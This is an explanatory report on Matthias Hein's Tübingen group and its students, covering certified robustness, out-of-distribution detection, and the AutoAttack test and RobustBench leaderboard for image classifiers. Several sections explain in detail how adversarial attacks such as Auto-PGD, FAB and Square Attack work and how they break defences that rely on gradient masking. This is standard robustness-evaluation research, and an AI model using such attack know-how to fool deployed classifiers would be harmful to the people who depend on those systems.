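# Matthias Hein's students and their influence on robustness testing and AI safety

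## Hein's group and what its students studied, 2017 to 2023

Matthias Hein holds the Bosch-endowed chair of machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany. According to *Matthias Hein*, the university's biography of him, he mainly works on making machine learning systems robust, safe and explainable, and on the theory behind deep learning. He was previously at Saarland University, where some of the research below began.

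Most of that research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and output a score for each class on a fixed list. The group studied two ways they fail. The first involves *adversarial examples*, inputs changed on purpose, so slightly that a person would hardly notice, to make a model get them wrong. Researchers first fix a *threat model*, the stated limits on what an attacker may know and change. A common one gives the attacker full access to the network and lets them change each pixel by up to a small amount. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can try every change, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower that bound. The usual defense is *adversarial training*, which means training a model on adversarial examples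 made during training.

The second failure can happen without an attacker. A network whose ten classes include dogs and trucks but no apes will still assign a picture of a chimpanzee to one of the ten, often with near-total confidence. Such a picture is an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, an input of a kind that the model's training did not prepare it to handle. In a hospital or a car, the model should have low confidence on such inputs so that a person or a backup system can take over.

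### The students

Francesco Croce worked on the first problem. By his own CV, Croce was Hein's doctoral student from September 2017 to September 2023, with a thesis on evaluating and improving the robustness of image classifiers. Alexander Meinke worked mostly on the second, and the university accepted his dissertation, Meinke's *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), in April 2023 with Hein as advisor. Julian Bitterwolf and Maximilian Augustin were doctoral researchers in the group as well. On the University of Tübingen's roster of former members, Bitterwolf left in 2024 and Augustin in 2025. (The roster also has David Stutz, whom Hein supervised jointly with Bernt Schiele.)

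Christian Schlarmann joined Hein's group as a master's student and stayed on for a doctorate. On his university page, he describes his goal as building models that both withstand adversarial changes and detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Maksym Andriushchenko was Hein's master's student and co-author, and he took his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne under Nicolas Flammarion. He co-wrote the papers that this report treats as the start of both lines of work.

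### A distance within which the answer cannot change

In 2017 new attacks kept defeating published defences, which came without proofs. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) computed a distance from a given input within which provably no change can alter the classifier's decision.

The idea is simple enough. Suppose the classifier picks class c for input x, so that the score f_c(x) is ahead of every other score f_j(x). As the input moves, that lead can shrink only as fast as the slopes of the two score functions differ. Divide the lead by the largest slope difference anywhere near x, and the result is a distance that the input can safely travel. "Near x" needs a radius R of its own, and the guarantee cannot reach beyond it, so the theorem takes the best R:

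guaranteed distance = max over R of min { R, min over j of [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / [largest ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖ for y within R of x] }

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and gives its two classes the scores 2x and x. At x = 1, the first class leads by 1 and the slopes differ by 1, so the guaranteed distance is 1. The scores tie at x = 0, exactly that distance away. The bound is exact for all linear classifiers.

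The denominator is hard to bound for a neural network. Earlier work had suggested using a single limit on the slopes that holds everywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded the slopes only near the input, and got guarantees about 1.4 to 8 times larger on average, depending on the dataset and the training method. They also added a term to the training objective, *cross-Lipschitz regularisation*, which penalises slope differences at the training points. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this improved robustness with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the guarantees were not clearly better.

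One of their pictures shows a handwritten 1 that they altered until the classifier classified it as another digit. For networks trained with two standard methods, the altered digit still looked like a 1. For the network trained with the new term, the change had to be more than twice as large, and the mistake was reasonable because the altered digit was on the border between a 1 and an 8.

The main limitation is that Hein and Andriushchenko could compute the guarantee only for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with each further layer. For a deep network, they could report only how large a change their own attack needed. That size rose by a factor of two to three, while accuracy fell slightly, but it is only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work and does not guarantee robustness. They closed by asking for more research on guarantees and noted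 that the field was focused on attacks.

The group went on to study both attacks and provable robustness. Croce's publication list begins with an attack on ReLU networks in 2018, then a 2019 paper with Andriushchenko and Hein on provable robustness. The group's best-known products, the AutoAttack test and the RobustBench leaderboard, came from its work on attacks.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far from their data

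The toy classifier also shows the other problem. A network turns its raw scores, or *logits*, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Its *confidence* is the largest of these probabilities. With logits 2x and x, the confidence in the first class is

e^(2x) / (e^(2x) + e^x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The classifier's confidence is 0.73 at x = 1 and above 0.9999 at x = 10. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be far more confident at x = 10, where there is no training data, than anywhere in that range. The growing lead that protects a decision against small changes also produces this false certainty.

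In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, presented at a conference in 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that nearly all standard ReLU networks make such predictions. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Their description of these regions drew on Croce and Hein's 2018 attack paper. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on the logits grow at constant rates, the fastest-growing one increases its lead over the others, and the confidence tends to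 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, a condition that an ordinarily trained network will hardly ever violate.

Rescaling the output afterwards does not help. Dividing the toy logits by 10 only moves the confidence seen at x = 10 to x = 100. For the same reason, a rule that rejects low-confidence answers will not catch these inputs.

The theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To test images, they scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the resulting images. The problem therefore also occurs with images,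 though this is an experimental finding and does not follow from the theorem.

Their remedy, ACET, borrowed from adversarial training. For each noise image, they searched nearby images for the one on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to give that image equal probabilities for all classes. On noise manipulated to raise confidence, ACET reduced a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 100% to 11%, where 10% is the lowest possible with ten classes, without increasing test error. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, mean confidence was 76% with or without ACET. Training on noise alone evidently did not prepare a classifier well for the images it might encounter in use. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had concurrently proposed outlier exposure, a similar method that used large collections of real images instead of noise, and Hein's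 students soon adopted such collections too.

### From far away to close by

The theorem still applied to networks trained with ACET, since they were ReLU networks. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the architecture. They added two density models to the classifier, one for the task's images and one for all other images, each a sum of 100 bell curves. The final output is a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution, with weights that depend on which density is larger at the input. Because they forced the bell curves for other images to be wider, that density is always larger far from the data, and the confidence provably approaches one divided by the number of classes.

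The same construction bounds the confidence over a whole ball around an input. Meinke and Hein used this bound to test other methods. They took 200 noise images and computed the largest ball around each in which their own model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the minimum. They then ran an attack that searched each ball for images that fooled the other methods. Against outlier exposure, one of the best detectors in ordinary tests, the attack succeeded for every noise image on all five datasets. Against ACET it succeeded for at most 3.5% of them, though ACET provides no guaranteed bound.

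Still, noise is easy to tell from photographs, and bell curves are too crude a model of images to help much with harder cases. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) addressed those cases in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* with *interval bound propagation*, a technique from earlier work on certified robustness. It feeds a range of values for each pixel through the network, instead of a single value, and computes the lowest and highest values that could come out of each layer. This gives an upper limit on the network's confidence for every picture within the range. Their method, GOOD, trains the network to lower that limit on OOD pictures. For one chimpanzee photograph, they could guarantee that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence stays below 22.7% however an attacker shifts the pixels by up to 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half of the 255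 brightness steps. A classifier trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on the original photograph but high confidence on a manipulated version.

Other groups saw the same weakness. Four months earlier, Chen, Li and colleagues at Wisconsin and Google had shown in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) that tiny changes to an image fool leading detectors. They proposed adversarial training on both ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but unlike the Tübingen work, their method gave no certificates.

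GOOD's certificates rely on interval bounds, which become loose in deep networks, so Bitterwolf and colleagues had to use fairly shallow networks. They reported 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost no loss compared with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, but a standard deep network reaches 95%.

### Certificates at almost no cost

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, removed most of that price by splitting the job in two. A normal deep classifier names the class. A small separate network of five layers, the discriminator, estimates only the probability p(in) that the picture belongs to the task at all. With K classes, the combined output is

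p(class) = p(in) · p(class given in) + (1 − p(in)) / K.

Mixing in equal probabilities narrows the gaps between classes but keeps their order, so the combination by itself cannot change the top class. Only the discriminator needs a certificate. If interval bounds show that p(in) stays below 0.2 everywhere around an OOD image, then with ten classes the confidence stays below 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.28, even if an attacker completely controls the deep classifier. Training a single yes-or-no output with interval bounds was also much more stable than GOOD's training.

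Meinke and colleagues restored the earlier guarantee by forcing all weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The values entering that layer are never negative and grow as the input moves away from the data, so under a mild condition p(in) falls to zero and the confidence falls to 1/K.

On CIFAR-10, the new model, ProoD, classified 94.99% of test pictures correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network. The table compares its detection scores with those of outlier exposure. Each score is the percentage of pairs of one ordinary and one OOD picture in which the ordinary picture gets the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50. "Attacked" scores are measured after an attack has altered each OOD picture by up to 0.01 per pixel, and "guaranteed" scores are lower bounds that hold for any such attack.

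| OOD pictures | Outlier exposure, normal | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, normal | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | under 1 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| House numbers | 97.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| Classrooms | 100.0 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Smooth noise | 99.9 | 1.5 | 99.9 | 38.8 | 38.2 |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so the true worst case is known to within 1.4 points, which is unusually tight. But the floors are around the level of guessing. They lie between 9 and 23 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, and between 53 and 67 for one trained on larger photographs of animals. A practical detector also needs a cut-off, such as one that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures. Meinke and colleagues concede that no method, including theirs, could then guarantee anything useful about how many manipulated OOD pictures would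 be accepted. The guarantee also depends on having a suitable collection of OOD pictures for training, and it doesn't cover manipulated pictures of the task's own classes. "Almost for free" fairly describes how little the method gives up, but the result is only a proof of concept.

Franco, Korth and colleagues, who were outside the group, later certified out-of-distribution detection for any architecture without extra training, using a different measure of distance (*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, 2023).

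The 2021 paper also contains an attack, which connects the group's two lines of work. When a network is trained for low confidence on OOD pictures, its confidence can become completely flat around them. An attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which confidence rises fastest, then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust whether or not it is. This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. Meinke and colleagues therefore ran several attacks, including two that Croce and Andriushchenko had helped to develop with Hein, from many starting points. Two published defences, ACET from Hein's own group and a later method by Chen and colleagues, turned out much weaker than reported.

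### Explanations, and faults in the tests

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Augustin, working with Meinke and Hein, combined the two kinds of robustness in one model by training it for robustness on both the task's pictures and OOD pictures. Meinke's dissertation reports that, as a side effect, this combination gives the classifier some of the abilities of an image generator. The classifier can be used to produce a *counterfactual explanation*, a change to a picture that would lead it to choose another class, which shows what its decision rests on. The altered 1 of 2017 was an early hint of this ability.

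Bitterwolf's last work in this line examined the test sets used to evaluate OOD detectors. Researchers commonly test OOD detection on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by mixing in pictures that supposedly show none of those classes. *In or Out?* (2023) found that the common test sets contained pictures that do show ImageNet classes. A detector that correctly accepted such a picture was marked wrong, so many detectors were better than their scores suggested. Bitterwolf and his co-authors built a new test set, NINCO, with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They inspected every picture by hand, which is why *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a reliable benchmark. Most detectors still could not be relied on to work with an arbitrary classifier, and many combinations of detector and classifier failed even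 elementary checks.

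## AutoAttack and RobustBench, 2020 to 2021

The faulty test sets that Bitterwolf uncovered had made good OOD detectors look worse than they were, whereas tests of adversarial robustness made defences look too strong. Researchers would test their own defences with a weak or badly tuned attack, fail to break them, and publish a high robust accuracy that someone else soon showed was wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs of robustness that had been accepted at ICLR that year. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and the other partly.

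*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, including Hein, 2018) showed that measured robustness can depend heavily on an attack's settings. The team trained a network on handwritten digits with logit squeezing, a recently proposed defence. Against the field's standard attack at its default settings, the network had 70.6% robust accuracy. Larger steps and 200 iterations instead of 40 reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 random starting points reduced it to 5.0%. The same changes reduced an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy much less, from 95.2% to 88.0%.

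Mosbach and colleagues advised researchers to search through many settings and starting points, but this lets people who test their own defences decide how strong the test is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) removed that choice by introducing AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that anyone can run on a new model without tuning.

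### Projected gradient descent and its two faults

The standard attack was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), in the form popularised by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD needs a *loss*, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct class. Each iteration takes one step guided by the gradient of the loss:

x_new = P( x + η · sign(∇L(x)) )

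Here η is the step size, and the sign function moves every pixel up or down by η. P then clips any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the threat model allows, or outside the valid range.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The logit-squeezing result shows why that evidence does not carry over to a network with masked gradients, where PGD may succeed from a few starting points in thousands and get stuck from the rest.

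One fault Croce and Hein identified is the fixed step size. Large steps jump over narrow peaks in the loss, small ones may never leave a poor region, and the best size differs from network to network. The loss also levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, so an attack with 1,000 iterations is not necessarily stronger than one with 100.

The other fault is the usual loss, *cross-entropy*, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. Its gradient is

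∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i,

where the z's are the logits. When the model is almost certain and right, 1 − p_y and all the p_i are close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. A computer with limited precision rounds it to exactly zero, and PGD stops moving. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Simply dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

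### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD, the first component of AutoAttack, replaces the fixed step with a rule. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

1. The first step size is twice the permitted change per pixel, large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step.
2. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move. This *momentum* keeps the early, very large steps from throwing the search about.
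3. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search has a long time to explore before it settles.
4. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
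5. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far, because small steps are only worth taking near a good candidate.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. This was a demanding test because a user would not know in advance which version was best for a given network. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best because they turned PGD into something like a random search.

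### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A better step size cannot help if the gradient is zero. Croce and Hein therefore also ran Auto-PGD with a new loss, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR):

DLR = − (z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. The loss is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. If the logits are (10, 8, 5) and the first class is correct, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(1000 − 800)/(1000 − 500), which is still −0.4.

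Cross-entropy behaves differently on the same numbers. At (10, 8, 5), the correct class has probability 0.88 and the gradient is usable. At (1000, 800, 500), the strongest rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest number single precision can hold, so the computer stores it as zero and the gradient vanishes.

An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR, so it avoids the vanishing probabilities but still depends on the scale of the logits. Across the tested networks, it gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. AutoAttack uses a variant of DLR that targets one wrong class, and runs it in turn for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

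### Two attacks that work differently

PGD looks for any mistake within a fixed limit. The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, began by treating the network as linear around the current image. The distance to the boundary between the correct class c and another class l is then about

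|f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖.

Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 guarantee uses the same ratio, but FAB calculates the slopes at a single point, so it gives only an estimate, which is enough to guide a search.

FAB picks the boundary that seems nearest and finds the closest valid image on it, using a fast procedure also from the 2017 paper. It does this from both the current image and the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two results, which keeps the search close to the original. DeepFool, an earlier attack built on the same linear approximation, did not use the original image this way and often changed the image more than necessary. When FAB reaches a misclassified image, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, looking for a smaller change. It has no step size to tune. Multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect FAB,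 because it changes the top and bottom of the ratio equally.

Square Attack, the fourth component, does not need gradients, unlike FAB. Andriushchenko, Croce, Flammarion and Hein introduced it in *Square Attack* (2019), which assumes an attacker who can see only the classifier's output scores. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with its colours shifted up or down by the full permitted amount. It then repeatedly picks a square at random, shifts each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

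Square patches work well against image networks because most of these networks slide small square filters across the picture, and a square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. In a test on an ordinary ImageNet network, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. On the digit network trained with logit squeezing, a single run of the attack brought robust accuracy down to 2.6%, below the 5.0% that PGD had reached with 10,000 starting points.

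### The worst case over four attacks

AutoAttack runs the four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. It uses 100 iterations for each gradient-based run and 5,000 queries for Square Attack, whatever the dataset or network. "Parameter-free" in the paper's title means that users have no parameters to set, because Croce and Hein fixed them.

They tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

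The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each of four CIFAR-10 networks classified correctly. In each case, the attacks could change a pixel by at most about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Network | No attack | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
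| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Pang and colleagues trained the network in the third row with a new loss in place of cross-entropy. When Auto-PGD used only cross-entropy, the network kept 89.48% accuracy and looked almost invulnerable. DLR and FAB each reduced its accuracy to zero. Pang and colleagues had noticed that cross-entropy worked poorly for attacking their model, so they used their own loss instead and got 31.4%.

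In their FAB paper, Croce and Hein had used the same network to separate the two faults of PGD. Under ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million reduced it to 12.9%, and also making the steps five times larger reduced it to 2.5%.

The strongest single attack lowered the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network to 31.19%. Combining all four lowered it to 29.35%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

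The re-evaluation also changed the ranking of defenses. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at this limit, the highest published figure was 68.7%, for a method by Zhang and Xu. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.45%, well below the network of Mądry and colleagues. A network by Carmon and colleagues, which combined adversarial training with extra data, ranked first at 59.53%. Most of the other leading models also used variants of adversarial training, so some of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from weak testing. The sample was incomplete because several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code.

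Croce and Hein had to adapt AutoAttack for classifiers with a random component. They averaged 20 gradient computations at each step, changed Square Attack's acceptance rule, and dropped FAB from the main procedure because tiny variations in the classifier can undo the small changes FAB finds. In all nine tests of such classifiers, robust accuracy was below the published figure, and in seven it was more than 10 points lower.

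### Can such a test be automatic?

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and showed that every one was less robust than claimed, although almost all had already faced adaptive attacks by their own authors. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which seems to contradict the idea behind AutoAttack.

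Croce and Hein also tested four of those defences, and AutoAttack lowered the published figures for all four by more than 10 points. A fixed test can evidently catch many of the errors that a specialist would find. A specialist might still find more, since AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robustness. Croce and Hein proposed it as the "minimal test" for any new defence and did not present it as the ultimate attack.

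### RobustBench

Researchers can use a reliable test to rank defences if they apply it to all of them in the same way. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, for that purpose. Croce and Andriushchenko shared first authorship with Vikash Sehwag of Princeton and Edoardo Debenedetti of EPFL. The other authors were Flammarion, Mung Chiang, Prateek Mittal and Hein.

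By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and earlier attempts at a common ranking had had problems. RobustML, a website that collected claims about defences, relied on outsiders to submit attacks, but they seldom did. DEEPSEC, a testing platform, reported the average result over several attacks instead of the worst result. An average can hide a complete failure. For example, the results of the four attacks on the network of Pang and colleagues average about 31%.

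RobustBench admits only models that its standard test can judge fairly, which led to three restrictions:

- **The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input.** Some defences round pixel values to a few levels, so a small change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Attacks without gradients still work but are generally weaker, and the usual remedy, a smooth stand-in for the rounding step, has to suit the particular defence.
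- **It must give the same output every time for the same input.** With a random classifier, a picture may be right in one run and wrong in the next, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition. The randomness also makes the gradients noisy.
- **It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.** Some defences do this for each picture before they name a class. Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually have to design losses by hand.

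These rules exclude some ideas that may have merit. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that randomness can improve robustness and even help to prove it, and that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable numbers to a complete list, and promised to lift a restriction once there is a dependable standard test for the models it excludes.

The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting submitted results. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained model. The organisers may temporarily list an entry without the model, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it. If any other attack gives a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists that figure too. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its authors added another attack.

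The 2021 version of the paper reported more than 120 evaluations and described the Model Zoo, a collection of over 80 of the models that anyone can load with two lines of code. Researchers had often tested new attacks on the same two well-known defences, which risked tuning the attacks to those two. The larger collection allowed a better test. It also let Croce and colleagues study side effects of robustness. Most CIFAR-10 networks trained against small changes to every pixel were less confident than their accuracy justified, and many were worse than ordinary networks at detecting OOD inputs. Augustin's network, trained for both kinds of robustness, did better.

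### The warning flag

The fourth network in the table, from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), led to a safeguard. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng wrote that this "purposely invalidates" the gradient at many points, and argued that it would prevent an attacker from using the gradient.

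The defense made some attacks ineffective. FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%, and the full set of attacks lowered it to 18.50%, compared with the published 52.4%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%, which showed that AutoAttack's estimate was also too high.

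An attacker with full access to a network can do everything that an attacker who sees only its scores can do, and more. If an attack that uses only scores does better than one that uses gradients, the gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues had listed this warning sign in 2018. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack, which uses only scores, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result, and RobustBench marks the entry as potentially unreliable. In 2021, the network of Xiao and colleagues was the only one with that mark. A defence that resists all four attacks without being robust would not trigger the warning, because the warning depends on Square Attack succeeding.

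Croce and colleagues invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on any model in the leaderboard, partly because designers might adapt new defences to a test they know in advance. They also cautioned that a high rank does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers are not limited to small changes in pixel values.

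## How the tests changed the field, 2021 to 2026

By 2026, AutoAttack and RobustBench were the usual way to test and compare robust image classifiers. Bunzel (2026) took all 186 robust models in *VanillaBench* from RobustBench and called AutoAttack "widely accepted". In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) wrote that researchers commonly test deterministic CIFAR classifiers with AutoAttack and report the results on RobustBench. Their own network has a random component, so they used AutoAttack's variant for random classifiers. They reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any figure on the leaderboard, but warned that the two tests are not comparable.

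Some researchers don't use AutoAttack as their main test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image models using PGD and an older single-step attack. They ran AutoAttack only as a cross-check, and it led to very similar conclusions. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) called AutoAttack more reliable but measured robustness with plain PGD.

Usage counts are hard to find. In early 2026, the code that Croce and colleagues published for RobustBench had 735 stars and 100 forks on GitHub. These figures reflect interest from programmers but are a poor guide to how many papers rely on the code.

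### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking now has 98 robust models dated 2018 to 2024, ordered by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has recorded for each. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads with 73.71%, and the 2021 leader is eleventh. Bunzel gives the highest robust accuracy as 75.28%, compared with 66.56% for the 2021 leader, but the higher figure is a result under AutoAttack alone.

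MeanSparse, the model with 75.28% robust accuracy, is the Bartoldson network with an added step that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, the step seemed to add about 1.5 percentage points. A later adaptive attack, which used a smooth substitute for the step to compute gradients, reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the step. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards show the same pattern for two other networks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

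| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, the apparent gain disappeared under an attack designed for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had this kind of error in mind when they argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. As far as anyone knows, such errors are rare on this leaderboard, where only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have a recorded figure more than one point below AutoAttack's. For 82 of the 98, the two figures are identical, which may mean that AutoAttack was accurate or that nobody has tried very hard to find a stronger attack.

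The leaderboard seems to have stopped growing. In April 2026 it had no entries from after 2024, and Bunzel found none in July. The latest news item on RobustBench's package page is from May 2022.

Progress has also come to require large amounts of data and computation. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Habibi and colleagues put the computation at more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and cite an analysis that found more computation alone is unlikely to bring such networks to human-level robustness.

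### Are the altered images too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued that AutoAttack changes images so strongly that a simple filter could detect the altered images. They attacked an ordinarily trained network with AutoAttack and five other methods, then trained a small classifier to recognise altered images from the strength of each spatial frequency.

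On CIFAR-10, one version of this detector caught every image altered by AutoAttack but missed 53% of those altered by DeepFool and 43% by Carlini and Wagner's attack. When Lorenz and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures to 32 pixels a side, the detector missed 11% of the images altered by AutoAttack, but at 64 pixels it missed only about 4%. They concluded that a test as strong as AutoAttack might hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

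The detector was better at detecting AutoAttack at the higher resolution, but the attack had not become weaker, since it fooled the classifier on every picture at both sizes. The problem is not specific to AutoAttack, because the detector caught ordinary PGD about equally well. A likely reason is that both attacks use the whole permitted change, whereas DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that works. Using the whole permitted change makes sense for measuring robust accuracy.

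A detector is itself a defence, so it needs an adaptive test. None of the six attacks was designed to evade the frequency detector, but two of them still got past it about half the time. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, say that early methods for detecting small changes to images "proved largely ineffective". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, write that newer attacks defeated these methods. An attacker who knew about the frequency detector would probably defeat it too.

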